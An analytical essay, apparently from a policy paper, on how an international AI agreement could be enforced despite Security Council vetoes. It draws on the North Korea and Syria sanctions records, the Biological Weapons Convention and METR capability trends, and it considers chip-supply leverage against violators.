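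The last two sentences are based on the record on sanctions. Russia ended two panels of experts by vetoing their renewal, once alone and once with China, and objections in committee stopped the Iran panel from ever starting work. A promise that covered only the first vote would still allow all of these actions.

Drafters of a veto-restraint pledge for an AI agreement should expect a demand for a vital-interests exception, and should probably refuse it. Advanced AI is close to the centre of both American and Chinese strategy, so either government could invoke the exception in almost any important case. But without one, the United States and China would be promising not to veto sanctions on themselves, and for over a decade they have refused to make a much smaller promise about atrocities committed by others. If only France and the United Kingdom signed, the pledge would probably change little,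 because neither has cast a veto since 1989.

A compulsory debate would be easier to get, and General Assembly resolution 76/262 already requires one after a veto. It does not cover cases where the Council fails to act without a veto. When the IAEA referred Syria to the Council in 2011 over its destroyed reactor, nobody put a draft to a vote, so the resolution would not have applied even if it had been in force. An AI agreement could require its own members to meet if the Council had adopted nothing within, say, 60 days of a referral, whatever the reason. It could also schedule that meeting before any mandate ran out and put a decision to the members, such as whether to suspend chip sales themselves.

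## How states enforced after a veto: North Korea and Syria

After Russia, sometimes with China, used its veto to protect North Korea and Syria, other governments kept investigating the two countries, publishing what they found and imposing their own penalties. Eleven governments set up a monitoring team for North Korea outside the UN. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided by majority vote to have the treaty's own inspectorate investigate Syria.

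### The oil cut that China and Russia blocked

The Council adopted ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, and all are still in force. The last, resolution 2397, committed the Council to restrict petroleum supplies further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one in early 2022, and the United States drafted a resolution in response.

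The final text, *United States of America* (UN Security Council, 2022), would have lowered the annual limit on crude oil shipments to North Korea from 4 million barrels to 3 million, and the limit on refined petroleum from 500,000 barrels to 375,000. It would also have banned North Korea from launching cruise missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons, and banned anyone from selling the country tobacco or buying its IT services.

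Some accounts give larger cuts because the first draft was harsher. The Jakarta Post (2022) reported in April that it would halve both oil quotas. Washington therefore gave up half of the proposed cut before the vote but still did not win over China or Russia.

On 26 May 2022, China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution to tighten sanctions on North Korea, which had thirteen votes in favor. China argued that reducing oil supplies would "sever a lifeline" for ordinary North Koreans during a coronavirus outbreak, according to the official record, UN Security Council's *9048th meeting* (2022). Russia called new sanctions a dead end. Both wanted a presidential statement, which would have imposed no new sanctions. The American ambassador replied that she had circulated her draft for nine weeks and had never seen the text of the statement China wanted, according to the United Nations'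 *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime* (2022).

China also said that the Council should choose its response through consultations. That was a weak answer, because the Council had already chosen petroleum and left only the amount open. The vote is a fair test of the kind of advance promise in Goldschmidt's 2008 plan. The Council had made that promise in resolution 2397 unanimously, but two permanent members then vetoed the resolution meant to keep it.

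### The end of the panel

The 2022 veto did not affect the existing sanctions or the panel of experts. The Council had renewed the panel unanimously for fourteen years, and the experts had published 20 reports.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the next renewal of the expert panel's mandate, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining. According to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, Russia's representative called the panel "a weapon" of the West and complained that it analysed newspaper headlines and poor-quality photos. He also objected that the sanctions on North Korea had no end date.

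Russia had wanted to tie the renewal to a one-year limit on the entire sanctions regime. Any permanent member could then have ended every UN sanction on North Korea a year later by vetoing an extension. The sponsors refused, but agreed to keep the panel's midterm report confidential.

The United States said Russia cast the veto because the panel had begun reporting on Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative said the veto was almost like "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". The timing supports this explanation. North Korea had started shipping munitions to Russia in September 2023, and the panel covered those shipments in its last report. In April 2024, with weeks left in the panel's mandate, three of its experts went to Ukraine to examine a missile that had hit Kharkiv. According to press accounts, they concluded that it was North Korean.

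### Eleven governments take over

The United States immediately said it would seek another way to monitor the sanctions, the Arms Control Association reported. In October 2024, the United States launched the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The team's steering committee first met in February 2025, according to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025). The team's mandate is to monitor and report violations of existing UN sanctions, and it cannot add new ones.

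The team has published three reports. The first, MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), covers the trade that the panel had begun to investigate. In 2024 North Korea sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles, over 11,000 troops and up to 9 million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition. In return, Russia sent air-defence equipment and far more refined petroleum than the UN cap of 500,000 barrels allows. Russia would probably have ignored a cap of 375,000 barrels too.

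Most of these figures come from "an MSMT participating state" that the team doesn't name, so outsiders can't check them. The team also prints a much lower estimate from the Open Source Centre, a research group, of 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds delivered over a longer period, though the two estimates may not cover the same types of ammunition.

The basic finding doesn't depend on either number. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, found Korean lettering on parts from missile wreckage it examined in Ukraine. Both governments had acknowledged the troop deployment a month before the report came out.

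The second report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), is about hacking and remote IT work. It puts North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts at no less than $1.19 billion in 2024 and no less than $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, mostly from the exchange Bybit. North Korea used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from the thefts and the IT work. Several security companies supplied data for the report. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) rates it among the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber operations.

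MSMT's third report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), came out in September 2026. The Council had required every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019, but the report estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 of them are still working in at least 17 countries. That is a wide range for a team with access to American and South Korean intelligence. Most of the workers are in China, and Russia disguises some of those it hosts as students. They earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

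### What the team lacks

Neither the panel nor the team could investigate inside North Korea, so both depended on what other governments and companies told them. The team probably gets more intelligence from its own members than the panel did. But the panel could approach any UN member in the Council's name, and the Council's resolutions urged governments to cooperate. The team represents only eleven governments, most of them American allies. Before publishing its third report, it notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond, but they had no obligation to answer.

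The panel also looked more neutral than the team. The Secretary-General chose its experts, who included Chinese and Russian nationals, so Beijing and Moscow found it harder to dismiss findings the experts had agreed on. But this arrangement also left the panel's reports open to pressure. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the experts to change a report that described Russian violations, and then blocked publication of the changed version. The team has no Russian or Chinese members who could dilute its reports, but no one outside the coalition checks them before publication. Its second report does discuss people in two coalition countries, Japan and the United States, who helped North Korean IT workers.

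The panel clearly had stronger legal standing than the team. Its reports were UN documents, and it could recommend names to the sanctions committee for listing. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) finds that some Council members seem to think the team lacks the authority of a body the Council created. It suggests that the team admit more countries and explain more about how it works.

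The team's coverage is also patchier, because it picks one subject at a time, while the panel reported on the whole sanctions regime twice a year. Private groups have filled some of the gaps. In June 2026 a human rights group in Seoul and a British research group published an investigation of North Korea's banned coal exports, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026).

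### Naming who used chemical weapons in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. The Council decided in resolution 2118 that it would impose Chapter VII measures if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again.

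Reports of chlorine attacks began within months. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, sent a fact-finding mission, but its mandate was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. In August 2015 the Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to create a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible.

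The investigators attributed three chlorine attacks and the April 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun to the Syrian government, and two mustard gas attacks to Islamic State. Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, began to oppose the investigators after they blamed the government.

| Vote | What the draft would have done | For–against–abstaining | Vetoed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | Sanctioned 21 people and organisations and banned helicopter sales to the government | 9–3–3 | China and Russia |
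| 12 April 2017 | Condemned the Khan Shaykhun attack and demanded flight logs | 10–2–3 | Russia |
| 24 October 2017 | Extended the mechanism for a year | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 16 November 2017 | Extended it for a year, in a revised American text | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 17 November 2017 | Extended it for 30 days | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 10 April 2018 | Created a new investigative body | 12–2–1 | Russia |

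The February veto broke the commitment in resolution 2118, much as the 2022 veto on North Korea would break the one in resolution 2397. In October Russia said it wanted to read the investigators' report on Khan Shaykhun before deciding whether to extend the investigative mechanism. The report came out two days later, and Russia rejected it, mainly because the investigators had not visited the town, which they considered too dangerous, and had taken no samples at the air base from which the attack was thought to have come. These were real gaps, but the investigators had other evidence, including chemical traces that linked the sarin to Syria's old stockpile. Russia's own proposal, which got four votes, would have extended the mechanism only on terms that reopened its findings.

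### The treaty's members create their own team

The United Kingdom then took the question to the OPCW in The Hague, where no country has a veto. Every member of the treaty can vote in the OPCW's Conference, which needs a two-thirds majority of those voting for or against. On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24, eleven more votes than it needed, to have the OPCW identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. That November it voted 82 to 30 against a Russian and Chinese proposal to review the decision, and 99 to 27 for a budget that funded the new investigation team.

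Syria refused to let the Investigation and Identification Team in. It worked from samples, witness interviews, satellite images and the earlier fact-finding mission's files, and named a culprit only where it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the evidence pointed to one. Between 2020 and 2024 it published four reports:

- The Syrian air force attacked Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine.
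- A Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine on Saraqib in February 2018.
- A Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.
- Islamic State fired mustard gas at Marea in September 2015.

The Douma case was the most disputed. Two former OPCW inspectors had publicly challenged the organisation's earlier account of the attack, and Russia often cited them to argue that rebels had staged it. The team examined and rejected that explanation.

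After the first report, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Twenty-nine members voted in favour, one more than the rules required. Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote in the OPCW's governing bodies, sit on the Executive Council and hold office. Syria still had to meet all its duties under the treaty, including accepting inspectors. In November 2023 the Conference voted 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions, to recommend that members also stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and equipment.

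That last vote drew less support, and far more members abstained. Governments seem to have been more willing to take away Syria's vote than to restrict their own trade.

### Whether these bodies have any authority

Russia and China argue that only the Council can appoint monitors for its own sanctions. North Korea agrees, and has called the monitoring team's work "illegal" (Daily Maverick, *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*). After the third report, it dismissed the team as a "ghost group" (Hou 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*).

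The team's members reply that the sanctions still bind every country and that they have to report on them because Russia removed the panel. This is a convincing defense of their right to report, since governments need nobody's permission to publish what they know about a violation and the team doesn't claim to give orders. The objection is stronger as a challenge to the team's credibility, because any group of eleven countries could accuse a rival in the same way.

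The dispute over the OPCW was more serious, because a treaty organisation backed the new team. Russia and China said that the Conference had rewritten the Convention without using the amendment procedure and had taken over a power that belongs to the Council. The sponsors answered that the Convention requires the Conference to oversee the treaty and promote its purpose, and that identifying an attacker is not a punishment. Their argument is stronger, because the Convention already requires inspectors who investigate an alleged attack to report anything that might identify a weapon's origin, and it lets the Conference suspend a member's rights. The Russian reading was not absurd, though, because the text never expressly gives the inspectorate the job of naming a culprit.

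### What survived the vetoes

| Task | North Korea | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing facts | Mostly survived, with more reliance on members' intelligence | Survived, because the OPCW's fact-finding mission never stopped |
| Naming the violator | Survived in the name of eleven governments | Survived in the name of the treaty body |
| Imposing costs | Old UN sanctions remain; new ones come only from willing governments | No UN sanctions; national penalties and the loss of treaty rights |
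| Changing conduct | No clear effect | Attacks became rare after April 2018, probably for other reasons |

States could still penalize violations after the veto, but only to a limited extent. In October 2026 Australia, the EU and the United States imposed sanctions over North Korea's overseas workers, its hacking and its dealings with Russia. The team's members and the EU said these sanctions built on the team's reporting (Global Affairs Canada, *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions*, 2026). The EU's targets included Samolet Group, a large Russian property developer, and a North Korean missile technician working in Russia (The Brussels Times, *EU targets alleged North Korea-Russia arms trade in expanded sanctions crackdown*, 2026). Such sanctions can cut a company off from European banks, but they place no obligation on China or Russia, where most of the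 workers are.

States also acted against Syria outside the Council. In January 2017 the United States sanctioned 18 Syrian officials over the joint investigators' findings, weeks before Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions. After the Douma attack, American, British and French forces bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites without the Council's authorisation. Most international lawyers considered the bombing illegal.

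North Korea's conduct hardly changed. Its foreign ministry said in response to the October statement that sanctions would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The US government calculated that North Korea stole another $400 million in cryptocurrency in the three months after the team's report on hacking, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). In April 2026, the head of the IAEA estimated North Korea's arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads.

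The vetoes can't fully explain this, because North Korea built much of that arsenal while the Council was united and the panel was at work. The best evidence that unity helped is the pause in intercontinental missile tests after resolution 2397. In 2022, the American ambassador credited the Council's warning for the pause, which she said had lasted five years, though it was closer to four. But North Korea was also holding summits with the United States and South Korea for part of that time.

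The attribution team for Syria came too late to be tested in this way. It published its first finding in April 2020, two years after the Douma attack. By then the government had retaken most of the areas where it had used chemical weapons, and it had been bombed for using them. Inspectors got real cooperation only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

Some of that delay was avoidable. The Conference took seven months after the last renewal veto to agree on a new team, and the team took almost two more years to issue its first report. On North Korea, the monitoring team issued its first report thirteen months after the panel ended. An AI agreement would not have to build a replacement after a veto if its inspectors had the job of naming violators from the start and its own members controlled the funding.

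## How AI breaches would differ from nuclear ones

No country that the IAEA has reported to the Security Council had a veto there, but the United States and China, the two countries with the leading AI developers, both have one. AI also changes much faster than a nuclear programme, so a delay that governments could tolerate in a nuclear case might make a penalty for an AI breach useless.

### Accusing a permanent member

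The closest precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. It binds the permanent members like every other party, but it has no inspectors. Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach can complain to the Security Council, which may then order an investigation, but any permanent member can veto it. The treaty's negotiators considered a suggestion that the permanent members give up the veto at least over investigations, but did not adopt it.

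The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly broke it on an enormous scale. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. The United States questioned the Soviet government about the outbreak in 1980 and later publicly accused it of violating the treaty, but no country filed a complaint with the Council.

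The Soviet veto meant that a complaint could not get investigators in, but it was not the only reason for holding back. The evidence was incomplete, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1989 a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, told British intelligence how large the programme was. Britain and the United States still raised it only in private with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, because they did not want to weaken him while they were negotiating with him over nuclear weapons. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. A government that discovered an American or Chinese AI breach could have similar reasons to keep quiet, whatever the voting rules.

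Russia became the first country to use Article VI in October 2022, eight months after it invaded Ukraine. It accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia had already taken the accusation to a special meeting of the treaty's members in September, but the meeting ended without an agreed conclusion. The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* notes that a large majority of participating states rejected the accusation in their statements, although many non-Western governments were more guarded.

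Russia asked the Council to create a commission of all fifteen members to investigate and report within about four weeks. According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), this would have been the first investigation the Council had ordered under the treaty. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted for the draft. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained, as the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) records. The draft was seven votes short of the nine it needed, so the three votes against it did not count as vetoes.

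The elected members mostly objected to the evidence. Mexico said Russia had provided none, and Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case" before any formal investigation. Norway found it "deeply problematic" that the accuser had also written the resolution. Its deputy ambassador, Trine Heimerback, explained in *SC: BWC* (2022) that Norway had abstained to protect "future good faith requests under Article Six".

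The complaint was so weak that its failure does not show how the Council would treat a strong one. The Council did let the United States vote on whether it should be investigated. But the draft would still have failed if Russia and the United States had both abstained as parties to the dispute, with one vote in favour and two against.

An AI agreement with its own inspectors would avoid part of this problem, because the Council would receive the inspectors' finding and not just one rival's accusation against another. India and Brazil called for a binding way to verify compliance with the biological weapons treaty in the 2022 debate. Governments had drafted one by 2001, with laboratory visits and independent investigations, but the United States rejected it.

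Some governments now avoid the Council altogether. When they accused Russia of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin, they could have complained to the Council under the biological treaty. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* explains why such allegations go instead to the OPCW in The Hague, which can at least investigate. But having inspectors and no veto does not guarantee an investigation of a great power. The United States imposed sanctions in 2024 after concluding that Russia's army had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian soldiers, but the OPCW never opened an official investigation, according to Wasil.

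### Fifteen months in AI development

The IAEA Board waited almost fifteen months after its finding against Iran to make the referral. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has a measure of AI progress that can be compared with that delay. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this "time horizon" doubles about every 3.6 months.

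In November 2026 the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If this time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, another fifteen months would bring about 4.2 doublings, an increase of about 18 times. The models could then complete tasks of up to about 490 hours, or twelve 40-hour weeks.

| Delay in an earlier case | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
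| Iran, notification to snapback, 2025 | 30 days | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Syria, last veto on investigators to a new mandate, 2017–2018 | About 7 months | 2 | 4 times |
| Iran, first referral to first sanctions, 2006 | 10½ months | 2.9 | 7.5 times |
| Iran, noncompliance finding to referral, 2025–2026 | 15 months | 4.2 | 18 times |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. Within that range, task length would grow 14- to 25-fold in fifteen months. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain.

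METR finds the clearest gains on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for instance, its staff found none of the designs useful. The gains on checkable tasks therefore do not show that AI becomes 18 times more capable in fifteen months, let alone 18 times more dangerous.

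AI also performs differently in real work than in tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

Equal multiples may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple, so the finding mostly concerns progress that models have already made.

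The Board could have acted in less than fifteen months. It chose to wait, whereas in 1993 it made the finding and the referral on North Korea in the same resolution. An AI board could do the same if its members wanted to. The trend also describes the best public models, and a violator's model might be well behind those or, if it were secret, ahead of them.

Still, a fifteen-month wait would probably do more harm in an AI case than it did in Iran's. Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* that the IAEA's last figure for Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium was 440.9 kilograms, and that inspectors have been unable to verify the stock since June 2025. The agency lost track of the material, but that amount of uranium does not improve while governments argue. A developer with a forbidden model, however, could use it to design the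 next one, and if the model sped up research, the developer's lead could grow before any penalty began.

The rule could also go out of date. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better algorithms to steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so a limit on the size of training runs would soon allow models it was meant to prevent. They want an expert panel to revise the limit regularly, based on tests of what models can do. After a fifteen-month case, the Council could be debating a breach of a limit that the experts had since lowered, or one meant to prevent a level of ability that every legal model had since surpassed.

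### Short warnings and agreed facts

Arms-control experts use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to build a nuclear weapon once it decided to. The 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep it at about a year, which would give other governments time to respond. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that breakout time in AI might be hours, minutes or even seconds for some specific but important changes. He adds that the most dangerous activities may take months or longer, and that nobody knows yet.

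A large training run that takes three months leaves time for an inspection and perhaps a thirty-day countdown. But if a company switches off a safeguard on a model it already has, every procedure described so far would be too slow, including a vote among the agreement's own members. Only controls already in place could work at that speed, such as monitoring inside the data centre or hardware that blocks unapproved jobs.

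Brundage also argues that good inspections do not settle what governments should do. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, yet Israel and the United States bombed the country. Governments agreed much less on whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors cannot easily establish. Brundage calls this a "last mile" problem and expects one in AI. Inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but would have far more trouble with the top thousand, or with finding out whether a company had disabled a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research.

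A recent exercise similar to an inspection suggests he is right to worry. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. To avoid helping other developers, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, but much of what it had seen could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it.

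Anthropic had invited METR in, but an accused company would probably be less forthcoming, and an inspection board would include governments that wanted the company's secrets. The board might have to vote on a summary of evidence that most members could not see. A permanent member that wanted to block a penalty could fairly object to that. It would be harder to object if inspectors had found undeclared uranium.

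Brundage still favours an inspectorate, partly because almost everyone wants to prevent some AI risks, such as systems escaping human control or helping people make biological weapons. Governments might well agree on minimum standards for those risks. Problems arise when a government thinks breaking the rules would make it safer, as Iran may have thought.

### Four invented breaches

An AI agreement might limit the size of training runs and have an inspection board that finds breaches by majority vote. Its drafters could send the board's findings to the Security Council with the veto unchanged. They could instead persuade the Council to limit the veto beforehand by agreeing that a chip ban will start thirty days after a finding unless the Council votes to cancel it. Or they could let the agreement's members decide by a two-thirds vote, as the OPCW does, and have each supplier apply the ban.

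The table shows how these arrangements would handle four violators. The times are rough guesses based on the earlier cases, counted from the board's finding.

| Violator | Who decides | Who can block | Time to a penalty | Realistic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent member | Council as it is | The violator | No penalty | An Assembly debate |
| Permanent member | Council, automatic ban | No single state, but the violator can ignore it | 30 days on paper | A ban that its allies may not apply |
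| Permanent member | Members | Its main suppliers | Months or years | Rivals stop observing the limit |
| Close ally of one | Council as it is | The patron | No penalty | An Assembly debate |
| Close ally of one | Council, automatic ban | No single state, but the patron can ignore it | 30 days | A chip ban that is as strong as the patron's supply is weak |
| Close ally of one | Members | Any major supplier | Days to months | Loss of chips and rented computing power |
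| State without a patron | Council as it is | Any permanent member, though none has much reason to | Weeks to months | A chip ban that binds every country |
| State without a patron | Council, automatic ban | No single state | 30 days | The same ban, sooner |
| State without a patron | Members | Any major supplier | Days to weeks | A cut-off that outsiders can undermine |
| Company | Council as it is | Any permanent member; later, any sanctions committee member | Months | Asset freeze and a place on the UN list |
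| Company | Council, automatic ban | Any committee member, unless the ban names companies itself | 30 days or longer | The same |
| Company | Members | Governments that host its computers | Hours to weeks | Loss of rented computing power |

If an American company trained a model ten times over the limit with the White House's approval, the United States, as a permanent member, could veto any penalty in the Council. Other members could try to act on their own, but the company's chips are designed in the United States and mostly made in Taiwan, which depends on American arms and would be very unlikely to cut the company off. If China were the violator, the United States could end any chip sales it still allowed, but it has already restricted many of the best chips, so it has less left to withhold.

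If one great power broke the limit, the most realistic response would be for the other to stop observing it too. Something similar happened with the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles on land. The United States accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. This penalized Russia by freeing the United States to build such missiles as well, but it also ended the ban. For AI, this penalty might be worse than the breach, since it would give the world two unrestricted developers instead of one.

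If a close ally that hosts a permanent member's troops were found to have a hidden training centre, the Security Council would probably respond much as it did to Syria's reactor, with no penalty and possibly no vote. Under the other two arrangements, the result would depend on which country is the patron. Russia could replace few of the chips its ally had lost, and China could replace rather more. Enforcement would be hardest against an ally of the United States, which could protect it by letting American companies keep selling to it. If the agreement copied the two-state Executive Council in the draft against superintelligence, either China or the United States could also block the finding of a breach.

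If a middle-sized country breaks the limit and no permanent member much minds seeing it punished, the Council can move very fast. It imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An inspectors' report would be less alarming than an invasion, so a response within weeks or months seems more likely. The Council is most useful in this case because a Council ban would also bind chip dealers and cloud companies in countries outside the agreement. But if the Council only punished states that no permanent member protects, others would have good reason to call the agreement unfair.

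**A company whose government will not act.** Suppose a start-up registered in one country rents computers in three others and exceeds the limit. Its government has joined the agreement but says it has no law against this and does not want one. A finding of a violation would normally be against the government, so the company might carry on while diplomats argued about whether the government had done enough.

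The nuclear record has one discouraging parallel, the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who admitted in February 2004 that he had sold nuclear technology to other countries. Pakistan pardoned him and did not let foreign investigators question him. The Council responded that April with resolution 1540, requiring every government to control such trade, but it did not penalise Pakistan. The United States imposed sanctions on people and companies in Khan's network only in January 2009.

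An AI start-up would be easier to stop if it depended on rented computers. The three host governments could order the data centres to cut it off the same day, without a finding against its home government or a Security Council vote. They would need the legal power to do so, which the agreement could require them to establish when they joined.

### Chip supply as leverage

Enforcement by members works better in several of these cases than the nuclear record suggests, because so few companies can supply what a violator needs. Brundage thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. Advanced chips depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and one Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, ASML, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons. A country that wants to stay near the frontier of AI also has to keep buying chips, because they become outdated within a few years,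 while a uranium enrichment plant can run for decades.

Suppliers can also act quickly when they have prepared. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States announced sharp restrictions on chip exports to Russia. The European Union, Japan, Taiwan and others followed within days or weeks. Russia would have vetoed any such measure in the Council. But American officials had spent months watching Russian troops gather and agreeing on sanctions with allies. A secret training run might give no such warning, so members would have to write the export restrictions in advance. The restrictions also did not stop Russia from getting chips through traders in other countries.

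Al Ramiah and colleagues propose going further than export bans, with a worldwide registry of chips, limits on production and chips that need a licence to keep working. The default would then favour enforcement, because a violator's licensed chips could stop when the licence ran out. They admit that not all the mechanisms requiring hardware changes are ready to use, and existing chips would not have them.

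An export ban leaves a large gap because it does not disable the chips a country already has. Suppose a violator owns 100,000 chips, needs 90 days to finish a forbidden training run and loses access to new chips on day 30. It could continue the run with the chips it has, and even if a tenth of them broke down every year, it would lose only about 2,500 during the run. Once the model was finished, the violator could copy it and run it on far fewer chips than training required. A ban would therefore work better against the violator's next model than against the one inspectors had found.

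The threat could also weaken with use. A government that expects to lose its chip supply has a strong reason to stockpile hardware or build its own chip industry, and China is already building one. A targeted government can also retaliate, as China did during a trade dispute with the United States in 2025, when it restricted exports of several rare earths, metals used in cars, weapons and many other products.

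Finally, a penalty that depends on a few suppliers gives each of them something close to a veto. The United States has more influence than anyone over both ASML and TSMC, because their products use American technology and the American military protects their home countries. A coalition could use that influence against most violators, but not against the United States or a country it had decided to protect.
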